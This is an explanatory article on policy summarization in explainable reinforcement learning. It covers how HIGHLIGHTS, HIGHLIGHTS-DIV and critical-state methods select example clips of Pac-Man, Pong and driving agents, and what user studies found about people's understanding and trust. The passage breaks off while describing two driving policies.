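# Policy summarization: explaining an agent by showing selected examples of its behavior

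## What a policy summary is and why examples have to be chosen

A policy summary is a small set of examples of an agent's behavior, chosen to give a person an idea of how the agent behaves in general. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The summary is usually a reel of short video clips, but it can also be a set of still pictures, a diagram or a page of text. People want such summaries because they have to choose between two systems, work next to one, or decide how much it may do without supervision.

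### One junction in Pac-Man

One example of an agent is a program that plays Pac-Man. In the version used in Amir and Amir's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), a regular pellet earns 10 points and a power pellet earns 50. For a short time after eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts that would otherwise kill him, for 200 points each.

The agent is the program that plays the game. Suppose it has reached a junction, with a ghost close by on the right, a row of pellets on the left and a power pellet up ahead. The state is the whole maze and the position of everything in it. The agent's possible actions are the four directions, and its reward is the points that follow. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for every state. In current agents the rule is usually a neural network, and it may give probabilities instead of a single action. A trajectory is a record of a series of steps, such as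 the next forty, with each state and the action taken in it.

One more quantity matters for almost everything that follows. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes distant rewards count for less. In an invented example, the agent at the junction has Q-values of 900 for up, 860 for left, 840 for back down and 100 for right. It hardly matters which of the first three it picks, but going right is a blunder. In an empty corridor, all four values might be within a few points of each other. Q-values are the agent's own estimates, and a poorly trained agent's estimates can be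 badly wrong.

Researchers model this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. The transitions in this game are partly random because the ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random.

### The problem in symbols

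Amir and Amir start from execution traces, which are complete recordings of the agent acting. From these one has to choose a set of trajectories

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩,

where each trajectory is a run of l consecutive states with their actions, ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩. The number k is the summary budget. It stands for the viewer's time and patience. The examples are runs and not single states because one action without its surroundings can be meaningless; nobody learns much from one second of a self-driving car. In their experiments Amir and Amir set k to 5 and l to 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps out of fifty simulated games.

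Limiting a summary to five clips sets a constraint but no objective, since any five clips satisfy it. Choosing between sets of clips requires a selection rule, the criterion by which a method decides what to show, and most of the research proposes such rules. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) explicitly defines the objective as picking the k examples from which an assumed model of the viewer would best reproduce the agent's policy, an idea taken from machine teaching. One can instead look for the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space.

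Traces contain only the states that the agent met during recording, so no selection rule can include in the summary a situation that never came up.

### Why not just watch the agent?

Nobody can watch a policy act in every possible state. A maze with a hundred pellets, each either eaten or still there, has more than 10³⁰ pellet patterns, without counting the positions of the ghosts. A self-driving car has even more possible states, because its state includes speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor. Performance figures are short enough to take in, but they leave out information a user needs. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a passenger who learns that a car has driven a million miles without an accident but still doesn't know which situations it cannot handle.

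The obvious compromise, watching from the start until time runs out, wastes much of that time (an hour of a car in a traffic jam, for example), and the viewer may lose interest before anything important happens. It can also mislead viewers, as Amir and Amir found when they included it as a baseline. Forty participants saw clips of two Pac-Man agents at a time and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. The opening clips were especially misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to judge, an agent trained for 200 games, which averaged 2,262 points, and one trained for 2,000 games, which averaged 3,826. The stronger agent seems to take more risks early in a game, and one participant wrote that it "made some risky turns which will end his play." The opening clips also left out its best skill, luring ghosts in and then eating them. Across all pairs, the odds of a correct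 choice were about twelve times higher when participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks moments when a great deal depends on the agent's action, than when they saw the opening clips.

Random clips avoid the bias towards openings, and they did much better in the same experiment. But they mostly show what happens most often, such as a car cruising along an empty highway, which is accurate but almost useless to the viewer. A small number of random clips will also usually miss rare events. If an agent blunders in one clip out of ten, five random clips will contain no blunder 59% of the time.

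### Strategy summarization as a research program

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne made the general proposal in the same year, in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018). They argued that "explainable AI" was too broad a goal to work on directly, and proposed a narrower one with three components. They developed the proposal at greater length in *Summarizing agent strategies* (2019), using a search-and-rescue robot as the running example.

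State extraction means choosing which examples to show. A rule can select states by how much the action matters in them, how well they cover the range of situations, how likely the agent is to meet them or, when a user has to choose between agents, whether the agents' actions differ. A rule can also aim at policy reconstruction, which means choosing examples that let the viewer work out the agent's actions in states that aren't shown. A more unusual suggestion is to have people program their own agents for the task and see which situations they handle separately in their code, on the assumption that people care about these distinctions.

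State representation is how each state is shown to the viewer. The robot may act on raw sensor readings, while its operator thinks in terms of a map and the chance of a collapse. Translating the readings into the operator's terms makes the summary readable, but it also affects what people conclude from it. In one experiment by Lage and colleagues, some participants decided that an agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by the color of the tiles. They had generalized from real behavior using a feature the agent had no access to.

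The interface is the last component. Video suits a robot or a car, but a plot of the market with the agent's action beside it would make more sense for an agent that invests money. Amir and colleagues wanted users to be able to ask for more examples, such as the riskiest situations or a scenario of their own. They also suggested that the system might test how a user extrapolates from a small summary and use the result to adjust the next one.

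Extraction seems to have received most of the attention since then. Saulières (2026) reviews literature up to 2024 in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and counts 29 works on policy summaries. Thirteen present sequences of states and actions, eight present critical states, and two compare policies. The other six use SHAP, which scores how much each feature of the state influences the agent's actions, so they summarize a policy without showing examples in the sense used here.

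A policy summary differs from an explanation of a single decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard terms: a local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. A local explanation normally comes after the agent has acted, whereas a summary is meant to prepare someone beforehand. For an agent that recommends medical treatment, a local explanation would explain why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. A summary would show a range of patients and what the agent would recommend for each. It gives no reasons, so viewers supply their own, and those may be wrong even when every example is genuine.

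### Four ways to test a summary

Researchers have mostly tested summaries on people with four tasks. The first, described above, is picking the better agent. The second, predicting actions, is more demanding. Lage and colleagues showed participants a summary and asked what the agent would do in nine states that were not in it. The third is deciding when to take control, as a supervisor would. Huang and colleagues showed people states from the game Pong and asked in which of them they would take over from the policy. The fourth is recognizing an agent. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave participants a summary and three short videos of different agents, and asked which video showed the summarized agent.

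These four measures of understanding an agent require different knowledge. To pick the better of two agents, a viewer needs only a ranking, which one telling clip can provide. Some of Amir and Amir's participants simply noted that one Pac-Man got caught and the other did not. That clip is little help in predicting which way either agent turns at an ordinary junction. Conversely, if two agents acted identically in 99% of states, a viewer could predict nearly all of their moves and still not know which was better, because the difference might lie in the remaining 1%. A viewer can recognize an agent from a single mannerism. Taking control at the right moment depends on knowing where the agent fails and on how much the viewer minds a mistake.

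The limited results fit this. Participants in the prediction study correctly predicted between 33% and 45% of the actions in a simulated medical task, where guessing would give 25%, and 37% to 38% in a grid world, where guessing would give 20%. So they learned something, but much less than the success at picking agents might suggest. In the Pong study, almost half of the viewers who had seen the policy act correctly in critical states still chose to take over in similar ones.

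The closest thing to a direct check is *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022), which asked viewers to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether it preferred eating ghosts or pellets, from clips chosen by the HIGHLIGHTS selection rule. These clips helped more than randomly sampled ones in Pac-Man but made no significant difference in a highway driving simulator. Even in Pac-Man, viewers of the selected clips recognized only about 30% of the time that the ghost-hunting agent put ghosts first, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers. With random clips, the figure was 12%. Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway simulator leaves agents little room to behave differently, so the selection rule may not explain the whole shortfall. None of these experiments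 tested the same summary on all four tasks, and the case for keeping the tasks apart rests partly on reasoning about what each one requires.

Summaries can also mislead when they are compared or combined. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the states that matter most to each, so their summaries look the same side by side even though each is reasonable for its agent. For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each member's most likely sequence of tasks separately may misrepresent what the team is most likely to do together.

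Asking viewers how well they understood cannot replace any of the tasks. For one pair of agents in Amir and Amir's first experiment, the selected clips clearly improved people's choices compared with random clips but did not change their confidence. Amir and Amir guess that this happened because viewers do not know what a summary has left out, so they have no reason to doubt that it was enough.

### From shown states to unshown ones

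What a viewer can justifiably conclude from a set of clips depends on how someone chose them. Suppose that five clips all show Pac-Man slipping past a ghost. If they are a random draw from the agent's games, they are decent evidence that close escapes are common. If an algorithm searched fifty games for the moments with the most at stake, they are not evidence that close escapes are common, but they are evidence of how the agent handles danger when it recognizes it. If they are the first five clips of a game, they support conclusions about how the agent plays openings. Viewers often do not know which selection rule was used, and even if the instructions explain it, they may still treat the clips as a representative sample. For each selection rule, we should therefore ask what the states it shows allow viewers to infer about the states it leaves out.

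## HIGHLIGHTS: clips of the moments when a choice matters most

Amir and Amir designed HIGHLIGHTS to find the moments when an agent's choice of action makes a large difference to what follows. A car that picks between two streets with similar arrival times isn't making an important choice. A car approaching a highway exit is, because missing the exit can cause a long delay. To find such moments automatically, they gave every state a score, which is the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

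I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is 800 at the Pac-Man junction described earlier, where going up was worth 900 points and going right only 100. In the empty corridor, it is a few points. The calculation needs only the agent's Q-values, so nobody has to label the interesting situations by hand. Amir and Amir took the formula from research on agents that teach other agents, where it helped decide when to give advice. Saulières traces the idea of state importance to work by Clouse in 1996.

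A high score means that the agent expects one available action to turn out much better than another. It doesn't mean that the decision is difficult or that the situation is common, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses well.

### How the algorithm fills a summary

The program runs the agent through fifty games and keeps two records. One is the summary, a list of at most five clips ranked by importance. The other holds the states and actions from the last forty steps. After each step, the program adds the new state and action to the second record, then scores the state's importance. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program adds a clip for that state. If the summary is full, the new clip replaces the lowest-ranked one only if the state scores higher.

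After choosing an important state, the program waits ten more steps before it copies the whole rolling record into a clip, so that viewers can see how the situation turned out. Each clip therefore shows the 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and the ten steps after it. The program also ignores the fifty states after each chosen state, which prevents overlapping clips.

The published pseudocode implies that this pause can make a clip miss the most important moment. Suppose a ghost closes in over twenty steps and the importance climbs from 300 to 800. If 300 is enough to enter the summary, the program takes that state and skips the later, more important ones. The clip ends ten steps later, perhaps before the importance peaks. The program also records the clip's importance as 300, so a less dramatic scene can replace it later. The problem shrinks as the summary fills with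 high-scoring clips, because a state then needs a higher score to get in.

Amir and Amir select clips during play because this takes less time and memory than storing every game, and because the algorithm can then run while the agent is still learning. They note that the algorithm could easily be changed to store the games first and choose clips afterwards, which would also allow each clip to be centered on the peak.

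### Making room for different situations

If the most important situations in a game resemble each other, HIGHLIGHTS may fill all five places in the summary with almost the same scene. Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state's importance with that of the most similar state already in the summary, instead of with the lowest importance in the summary. It adds the new state only if that state is the more important of the two. This requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two states when each is written as a list of numbers.

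In an invented example, the summary has room for only two clips. The agent meets a ghost scene with importance 9, then a power pellet with importance 4, then another ghost scene with importance 8.5. Under the basic rule, the first two scenes fill the summary, and the second ghost scene then replaces the pellet because 8.5 is greater than 4, so the viewer sees only ghost scenes. Under the diverse rule, the program compares the second ghost scene with the first and leaves it out because 8.5 is lower than 9. The pellet stays, and the viewer sees how the agent handles both situations.

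The diverse rule doesn't guarantee variety, however. Suppose an unfilled summary accepts whatever arrives, as it does in the basic version. If the two ghost scenes come first, both get in, and the program then rejects the pellet because it is less important than the ghost scene it resembles more. The program can also reject a new kind of scene that is more important than one already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds the ghost (9) and the pellet (4), and the agent reaches a tunnel with importance 6. If the tunnel looks slightly more like the ghost scene than like the pellet, the program compares it only with the ghost scene and rejects it, even though it differs from both.

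A later version doesn't depend on the order in which scenes occur. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recorded 10,000 steps of play, ranked the states and worked down the list, skipping any state that was too similar to those already chosen. They set the similarity limit by measuring the distances between pairs of states in a random sample of 1,000 and taking 3% of that distribution. In the example above, their version would choose the ghost and the pellet in any order of scenes, as long as the two ghost scenes fell within the limit.

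Leaving out similar scenes also hides how often each kind of scene occurs. A ghost clip may represent hundreds of similar scenes or the only such scene in fifty games.

### Choosing between Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir tested both versions on people. Besides the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games, they used one trained for 400 games, which averaged 2,732 points. The 200-game and 400-game agents were the hardest pair to tell apart, since their averages differed by only 470 points. In the first experiment, each of the 40 participants judged all three pairs with three kinds of summary, making nine choices, and earned ten cents for each correct one. The clips hid the game score, so participants had to judge the play itself.

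The twelvefold improvement in the odds of a correct choice, mentioned earlier, came from comparing HIGHLIGHTS with opening clips. Against random clips, a fairer baseline, HIGHLIGHTS improved the odds by a factor of 2.38, so much of the twelvefold improvement was due to a misleading baseline. If people chose correctly 70% of the time with random clips, for instance, a factor of 2.38 would raise that to about 85%. Amir and Amir follow a convention that calls a factor between 1.5 and 3 a small effect and anything above 5 a large one.

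The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir sensibly suggest that the weakest and strongest agents play so differently that people can distinguish them even from random clips, while the two weakest are hard to tell apart with any summary. If so, a good selection rule would be most useful for moderate differences between agents.

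The second experiment, with 48 new participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with HIGHLIGHTS and with random clips. For the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with HIGHLIGHTS. The other two pairs showed no significant difference. Participants using HIGHLIGHTS did worse on the hardest pair than those in the first experiment, which might have exaggerated the gain, but the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS results from both experiments. Against random clips, the odds ratio was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and this time the advantage held for all three pairs.

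Participants' reasons show how the diverse clips helped. Many pointed out that a ghost caught the 200-game agent in one clip, or that the 400-game agent ate ghosts in another. These clues led to the right answer, but a single capture is weak evidence of how often an agent gets caught. A slightly different set of simulated games might have produced a clip of the better agent being caught instead. Amir and Amir noted that viewers might give too much or too little weight to particular events, and suggested that summaries should include how likely each situation is.

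The experiments have a related weakness. Everyone who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips of a given agent seems to have seen the same five, whereas the random clips could vary from person to person. The 88 participants are a reasonable sample of viewers, but the selected summaries come from only three agents. The statistics are therefore evidence that these particular summaries helped people, but much weaker evidence of how reliably the algorithm would produce a helpful summary for another agent.

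Participants' confidence was only loosely related to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they were more confident with random clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips on one of the comparisons, but random clips did not make them significantly more accurate on any. In the second, they made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips but were no more confident. They were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with basic HIGHLIGHTS on both the hardest and the easiest pair, but significantly more accurate only on the hardest.

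### Better clips or more explanation per clip

The 2018 agents were simple, each calculating its Q-values as a weighted sum of seven game features. Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether the method would also work for neural networks that learn from screen pixels, and whether viewers would understand more if the clips also showed what the network was responding to.

Three agents trained on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man for five million steps each, with different rewards. A regular agent received the game's normal points. A second received reward only for eating power pellets. The third received normal points but lost an additional 100 whenever a ghost caught it, a penalty meant to make it avoid ghosts more. The agents therefore differed in their goals, not only in skill as in the earlier experiments.

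The additional explanation was a set of saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of an input that contributed most to a network's output. The technique starts with the Q-value of the agent's action and works backwards through the network, dividing that value among the neurons that produced it until every pixel has a share. Huber and colleagues used a variant that follows only the strongest contributor through some of the layers, so the map marks a few spots rather than half the maze. They overlaid the maps on the video in green. When they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, the maps changed, so the maps did reflect something the network had learned. But the maps barely depended on which action was being explained. They could show, for example, that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man, but not why it turned left rather than right.

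The experiment split 133 participants roughly equally among four conditions: random clips, random clips with heat maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with heat maps. Each summary had five clips, and each clip showed a chosen state and the ten states on either side of it. The researchers made ten different random summaries of each agent so that one lucky or unlucky draw wouldn't decide the result.

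Participants first described each agent's strategy in their own words and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six that included power pellets, ghosts and cherries. Huber and colleagues added points for correct objects and subtracted points for wrong ones, using an answer key that two of them wrote before the study. Participants then chose the better player from each pair of agents, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

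| What participants saw | Object score, summed over three agents | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the heat maps. Better clips significantly raised the object score with and without heat maps. Without heat maps, they also significantly raised the share of correct choices between agents, which was 54% with random clips, hardly better than guessing. With heat maps, the difference between 65% and 71% was too small to rule out chance. Adding heat maps did not significantly improve either measure, though with random clips the rise in correct choices from 54% to 65% fell just short of significance.

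Huber and colleagues had expected heat maps to help more than a change of clips with the questions about strategy, since heat maps show what an agent responds to, but the result was the opposite. The clips helped people identify goals such as eating power pellets, while the heat maps helped some of them notice that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. People who had both wrote somewhat better descriptions, scoring 2.13 on average against 1.50 for those who had only HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, but this difference wasn't significant either.

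The summaries probably helped viewers identify an agent's goals partly because viewers could learn from which situations were selected, as well as from the agent's actions in them. The power-pellet agent received no reward for ghosts or ordinary pellets, so its Q-values should differ most where it can gain or lose a power pellet. A summary of its most important states should show many power pellets. The selection of situations is valid evidence of an agent's goals as long as its Q-values reflect those goals.

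The heat maps had practical problems too. Fewer than a third of the explanations from people who saw them mentioned the green highlighting, and some participants found it hard to follow in a video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many parts of the maze, when in fact it had not yet learned which parts were important. The few participants with a background in AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when choosing between agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

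When explaining their answers about strategy, participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without heat maps gave the most unjustified explanations, an average of 0.66 per person compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group. This did not happen when participants chose between agents, and Huber and colleagues treat the result only as something to investigate. One possible explanation is that dramatic clips encourage viewers to supply their own story.

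The answer key also needs some caution, because the researchers based it largely on the training rewards, which don't perfectly reflect what a network learned to do or look at. They acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain a true account of an agent's reasoning to compare with people's answers. They also point out that any study of explanations for single decisions has to choose which decisions to explain, often by hand, and that this choice may affect the results as much as the explanation being tested.

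Septon and colleagues later replaced the heat maps with reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards, such as those for pellets and ghosts. They showed these parts as bars, which helped people identify agents' priorities in both Pac-Man and the highway simulator. When people had the bars, choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random gave no significant overall improvement, perhaps because the bars already nearly showed people the answer.

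### One terrible option can decide the score

The importance score uses only the highest and lowest Q-values, and the lowest may belong to an action that no competent agent would take. At the Pac-Man junction, the four directions were worth 900, 860, 840 and 100, so the importance is 800 even though three of the directions are good. At a corner with ghosts approaching from several sides, the values might be 900, 300, 280 and 250. Only one direction is good there, but the importance is 650. HIGHLIGHTS would choose the junction over the corner, even though the junction shows the viewer only that the agent avoided one obvious mistake, while the corner would show whether it could find the only good way out.

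The problem grows with the number of possible actions, as Amir and Amir acknowledge. For example, a self-driving car can nearly always steer into a barrier. If doing so is about equally bad everywhere, the lowest Q-value hardly varies, and the score mostly reflects the value of the best action. A calm stretch of road with high expected reward could then score higher than a difficult merge.

Huber and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with Atari Pac-Man, which has nine actions, while the earlier game had at most four. Some of these actions, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so they had little experience of the results, and the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. The worst value then reflects gaps in the agent's training more than the danger of the situation. Huber and colleagues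 therefore replaced the formula with the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would give the corner a score of 600 and the junction only 40. Their successful result is thus evidence for the general approach of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but not for the original score.

Amir and Amir had proposed other remedies, including the variance of the Q-values, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Variance takes every action into account, but it does not solve the problem in this example. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 333 at the junction and 270 in the corner. The junction still comes first because a single very low Q-value is enough to make the spread large.

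Even with accurate Q-values, selecting the highest-scoring states favors certain kinds of moments. In a Pac-Man example in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), those states had Pac-Man right next to food, where the choice between eating it and turning away made a large difference. A viewer who wants to understand the agent's strategy learns little from such moments.

The score is even worse at detecting strategies that develop gradually. Each Q-value assumes that the agent takes one particular action and then returns to its usual policy. If Pac-Man can undo a wrong turn two steps later, that turn barely reduces the expected return, so the state gets a low score. An agent might always clear the left half of the maze first through a long series of low-stakes turns, and this habit could account for most of its play without ever appearing in a HIGHLIGHTS summary. Discounting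 also lowers the scores of choices with distant consequences. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 37% of its value. As a result, the clips mostly show decisions whose consequences are large, fairly immediate and hard to reverse.

### Dangers that the agent fails to recognize

The score also depends on the agent's own estimates, which is the more serious problem for anyone using a summary to look for weaknesses. Suppose an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous. Next to a ghost, it might value the four directions at 50, 49, 49 and 48, which gives an importance of 2. The agent may well walk into the ghost and die, but because its estimates miss the danger, HIGHLIGHTS will leave out the scene and choose others where the agent expects a lot of points.

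The 2018 experiments offer weak evidence of this. Participants also saw two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful for judging its abilities. They significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to the alternatives only for the agent trained for 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest two explanations, which the ratings can't distinguish. The weaker agents' less accurate Q-values may have led to a poorer choice of clips. The other, simpler explanation is that a weak agent has few skills, so all its clips look much the same.

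A high-scoring clip usually shows the agent doing something that it rates far above the worst alternative, because an agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such clips as representative of an agent's best performance. Bad play can still appear in a summary if the agent recognizes that a lot is at stake but misjudges which action is best, or if the ghosts make a random move that is unlucky for the agent. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the weakest agent, for example, included its capture by a ghost. But good clips offer little reassurance about dangers that the agent does not recognize, because an agent that overlooks a danger can produce as impressive a summary as a safe one.

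Amir and Amir's main proposal for this problem is to combine the importance scores of several agents. A state that one agent rates as harmless would still be selected if others rated it as critical. This should work well when the agents have different weaknesses, but agents that learned from similar games may share the same gap, and averaging their scores will not reveal it. Amir and Amir also suggest scoring whole trajectories instead of single states, which might help with gradual strategies, and letting people explore an agent's behavior beyond the clips the algorithm chose.

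*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) followed up the last suggestion with a system that lets people request clips by describing how they should begin and end, and what should happen in between. One test agent was designed to drive normally along a simulated highway until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then to try to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students tried to work out what triggered such changes in behavior. Five could watch up to forty HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in order of importance, and eight could request clips. Amitai and colleagues report that those who made requests did better, though the groups were far too small to say by how much.

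One participant guessed that the agent's fault was related to being above another car, perhaps only in the second lane. To check, the participant wanted clips of the agent above a car in the second lane, clips of it above a car in other lanes, and some random clips to see normal driving. The participant needed uneventful clips as much as dramatic ones, because only they can show where the fault does not occur. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV ranks clips by what is at stake for the agent, so a fixed summary made this way will tend to rank uneventful clips low or leave them out.

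## Critical states: deciding when to trust a driving policy

If an agent has never learned that something is dangerous, its HIGHLIGHTS summary will probably leave the danger out, and the viewer has no way of knowing. To make use of such gaps, Huang and colleagues proposed showing people an agent's critical states, in which its policy strongly prefers a few actions over all others. Viewers compare these with the states they consider critical themselves, and a mismatch warns them that the policy may not be trustworthy.

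Their illustration is a self-driving car that rates three situations as critical and stops in all of them: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One potential passenger sees that the car doesn't need to stop at an empty crosswalk and refuses to ride. Another accepts the ride but notices that none of the examples shows a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and gets ready to take control if that happens.

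### Two definitions

The first definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. A state s is critical if

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t,

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a and t is a threshold that the researcher sets. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. If one action has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

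Low entropy is only a useful sign if the agent acts randomly when little is at stake, and ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. Suppose that keeping to the middle of an empty lane is worth 10 and drifting slightly to the left is worth 9.9. An ordinary agent may keep to the middle every time, which gives an entropy of zero, the same as when it always brakes for a child. Every state would then count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method that pays the agent a bonus for randomness. The agent maximizes

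E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)))],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and α sets how much randomness is worth compared with ordinary reward. Such an agent learns to vary its actions where that costs little and to act purposefully where it would cost a lot.

The second definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions. The left-hand side is what the agent expects to lose by choosing one action at random instead of the best one.

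The value-based definition was more reliable in practice, because an agent can collect the bonus for randomness without behaving randomly. For example, a simulator might accept steering commands between −1 and 1 and trim anything outside that range. An agent that needs to turn hard could then spread its commands between 1 and 5. Its entropy would be high even though the car made the same turn every time, so the entropy rule would fail to flag the state as critical. The Q-values would still show that the other steering angles were much worse.

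### Comparing the scores on two states

Two invented states with four actions each show how the value-based score differs from the HIGHLIGHTS score, which is a state's highest Q-value minus its lowest.

| Q-values of the four actions | Max minus min | Max minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

Max minus min is the same for both states in the table. Max minus mean is three times as high when three of the four actions are bad, so it gives higher scores to states with only one good action. It also reverses the order of the two Pac-Man scenes from the previous section. The junction with three good directions scores 225, and the corner with only one scores about 468. Variance is 18.75 for both states in the table, so it cannot distinguish them. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) nevertheless uses variance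 to find critical states, to tell an agent when to stop exploring during training.

Averaging reduces the influence of a single terrible action but doesn't remove it. If the fourth action in the first state were worth −1,000 instead of 0, max minus mean would be 252.5, far above the score of the state with only one good action. The score also depends on how the designer lists the actions, since duplicating a bad action lowers the mean and so raises the score.

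It isn't obvious that the first state should have a low score. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight road with no traffic, which seems uncritical even though a driver who suddenly turned the wheel could hit a wall. As one remedy, the paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, which would make the empty road less critical for a driver who never swerves than for one who sometimes does.

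### Three cases at the wheel

The method is meant to help people twice. Before using an agent, they look at its critical states and can reject it if the states or the actions make no sense. If they go ahead, they supervise it and can take control. Huang and colleagues argue that the user will then know what to do in any state, because it must fall into one of three cases:

- The user does not consider the state critical. The user doesn't mind which action the agent takes and has no reason to take control.
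- Both the user and the agent's scores mark the state as critical. The user has already approved the agent's actions in such states and should trust it.
- The user considers the state critical, but the agent's scores do not. The user should take control immediately.

Without the summary, the user would know that a situation was critical but not whether the agent had recognized it, and might take control unnecessarily.

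The argument works only if people can notice what is missing from a set of examples, which is hard even with a well-made summary. For their driving study, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the 1,000 with the highest scores as critical states. They grouped these into ten clusters by similarity of activity in the network's last hidden layer, and showed the most critical state from each. If none of the ten shows a car cutting in ahead, the agent may not rate that situation as critical. The situation could also be among the 990 critical states that the viewer didn't see, or it may never have come up during recording. Huang and colleagues say the main drawback of the approach is that users have to know the task and generalize correctly from the examples.

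The first case also has a gap. People consider an empty road uncritical because they assume the car won't swerve into a wall. If a flaw in the policy makes the car swerve, they will care very much which action it takes, and by then it may be too late to intervene.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) avoids the problem of missing examples by having the tester work out their own critical states and check whether the agent's action in each is among the best by the tester's values. However, the tester needs explicit Q-values, which an ordinary passenger doesn't have. The paper also explains why a tester can't just ask an agent for its critical states and compare the two lists. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes every gap between Q-values ten times larger, so more states pass a fixed threshold.

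### Pong with planted errors

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to different faults. They built sets of Pong states by hand instead of taking them from a trained agent, so that each set contained at most one kind of error. A Pong state is critical when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and the paddle has to move at once. The 72 participants first judged which of six states were critical, and agreed on two. They then either saw one of the five sets or read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Finally, they rated the policy and said whether they would take control in each of the six states.

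Showing a wrong action had by far the strongest effect. Participants who saw the policy move the wrong way in a critical state trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than participants who saw a set with no mistakes (p < 0.0001 for all three ratings). They also took control significantly more often in one weakly critical state, and more often in one of the two critical states (p = 0.05).

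Missing critical states did not significantly lower any of the ratings. The set with this fault included an example of the paddle correctly reaching a ball, but none in which it had to move up at once, so the policy would probably miss balls coming from above. Participants who saw sets with missing or unnecessary critical states tended to take control more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). With about twelve people per set, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

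This result is a problem for the three-case argument, because the user has to notice a missing state to know when to take over. Pong is a simple game, and the participants had judged a state of the missing kind a few minutes earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that because the game is simple, people may have assumed that a policy that handled one critical state would handle the others. If so, people would be more suspicious of a car, but they would also have many more situations to check for.

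### Two policies with nearly the same crash rate

The main study used two real policies, trained to steer a car past slower traffic in a highway simulator. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 steps on average. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once per 640 steps, only about 9% more often. Some crashes were unavoidable because the agent could steer but not brake. More importantly, B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

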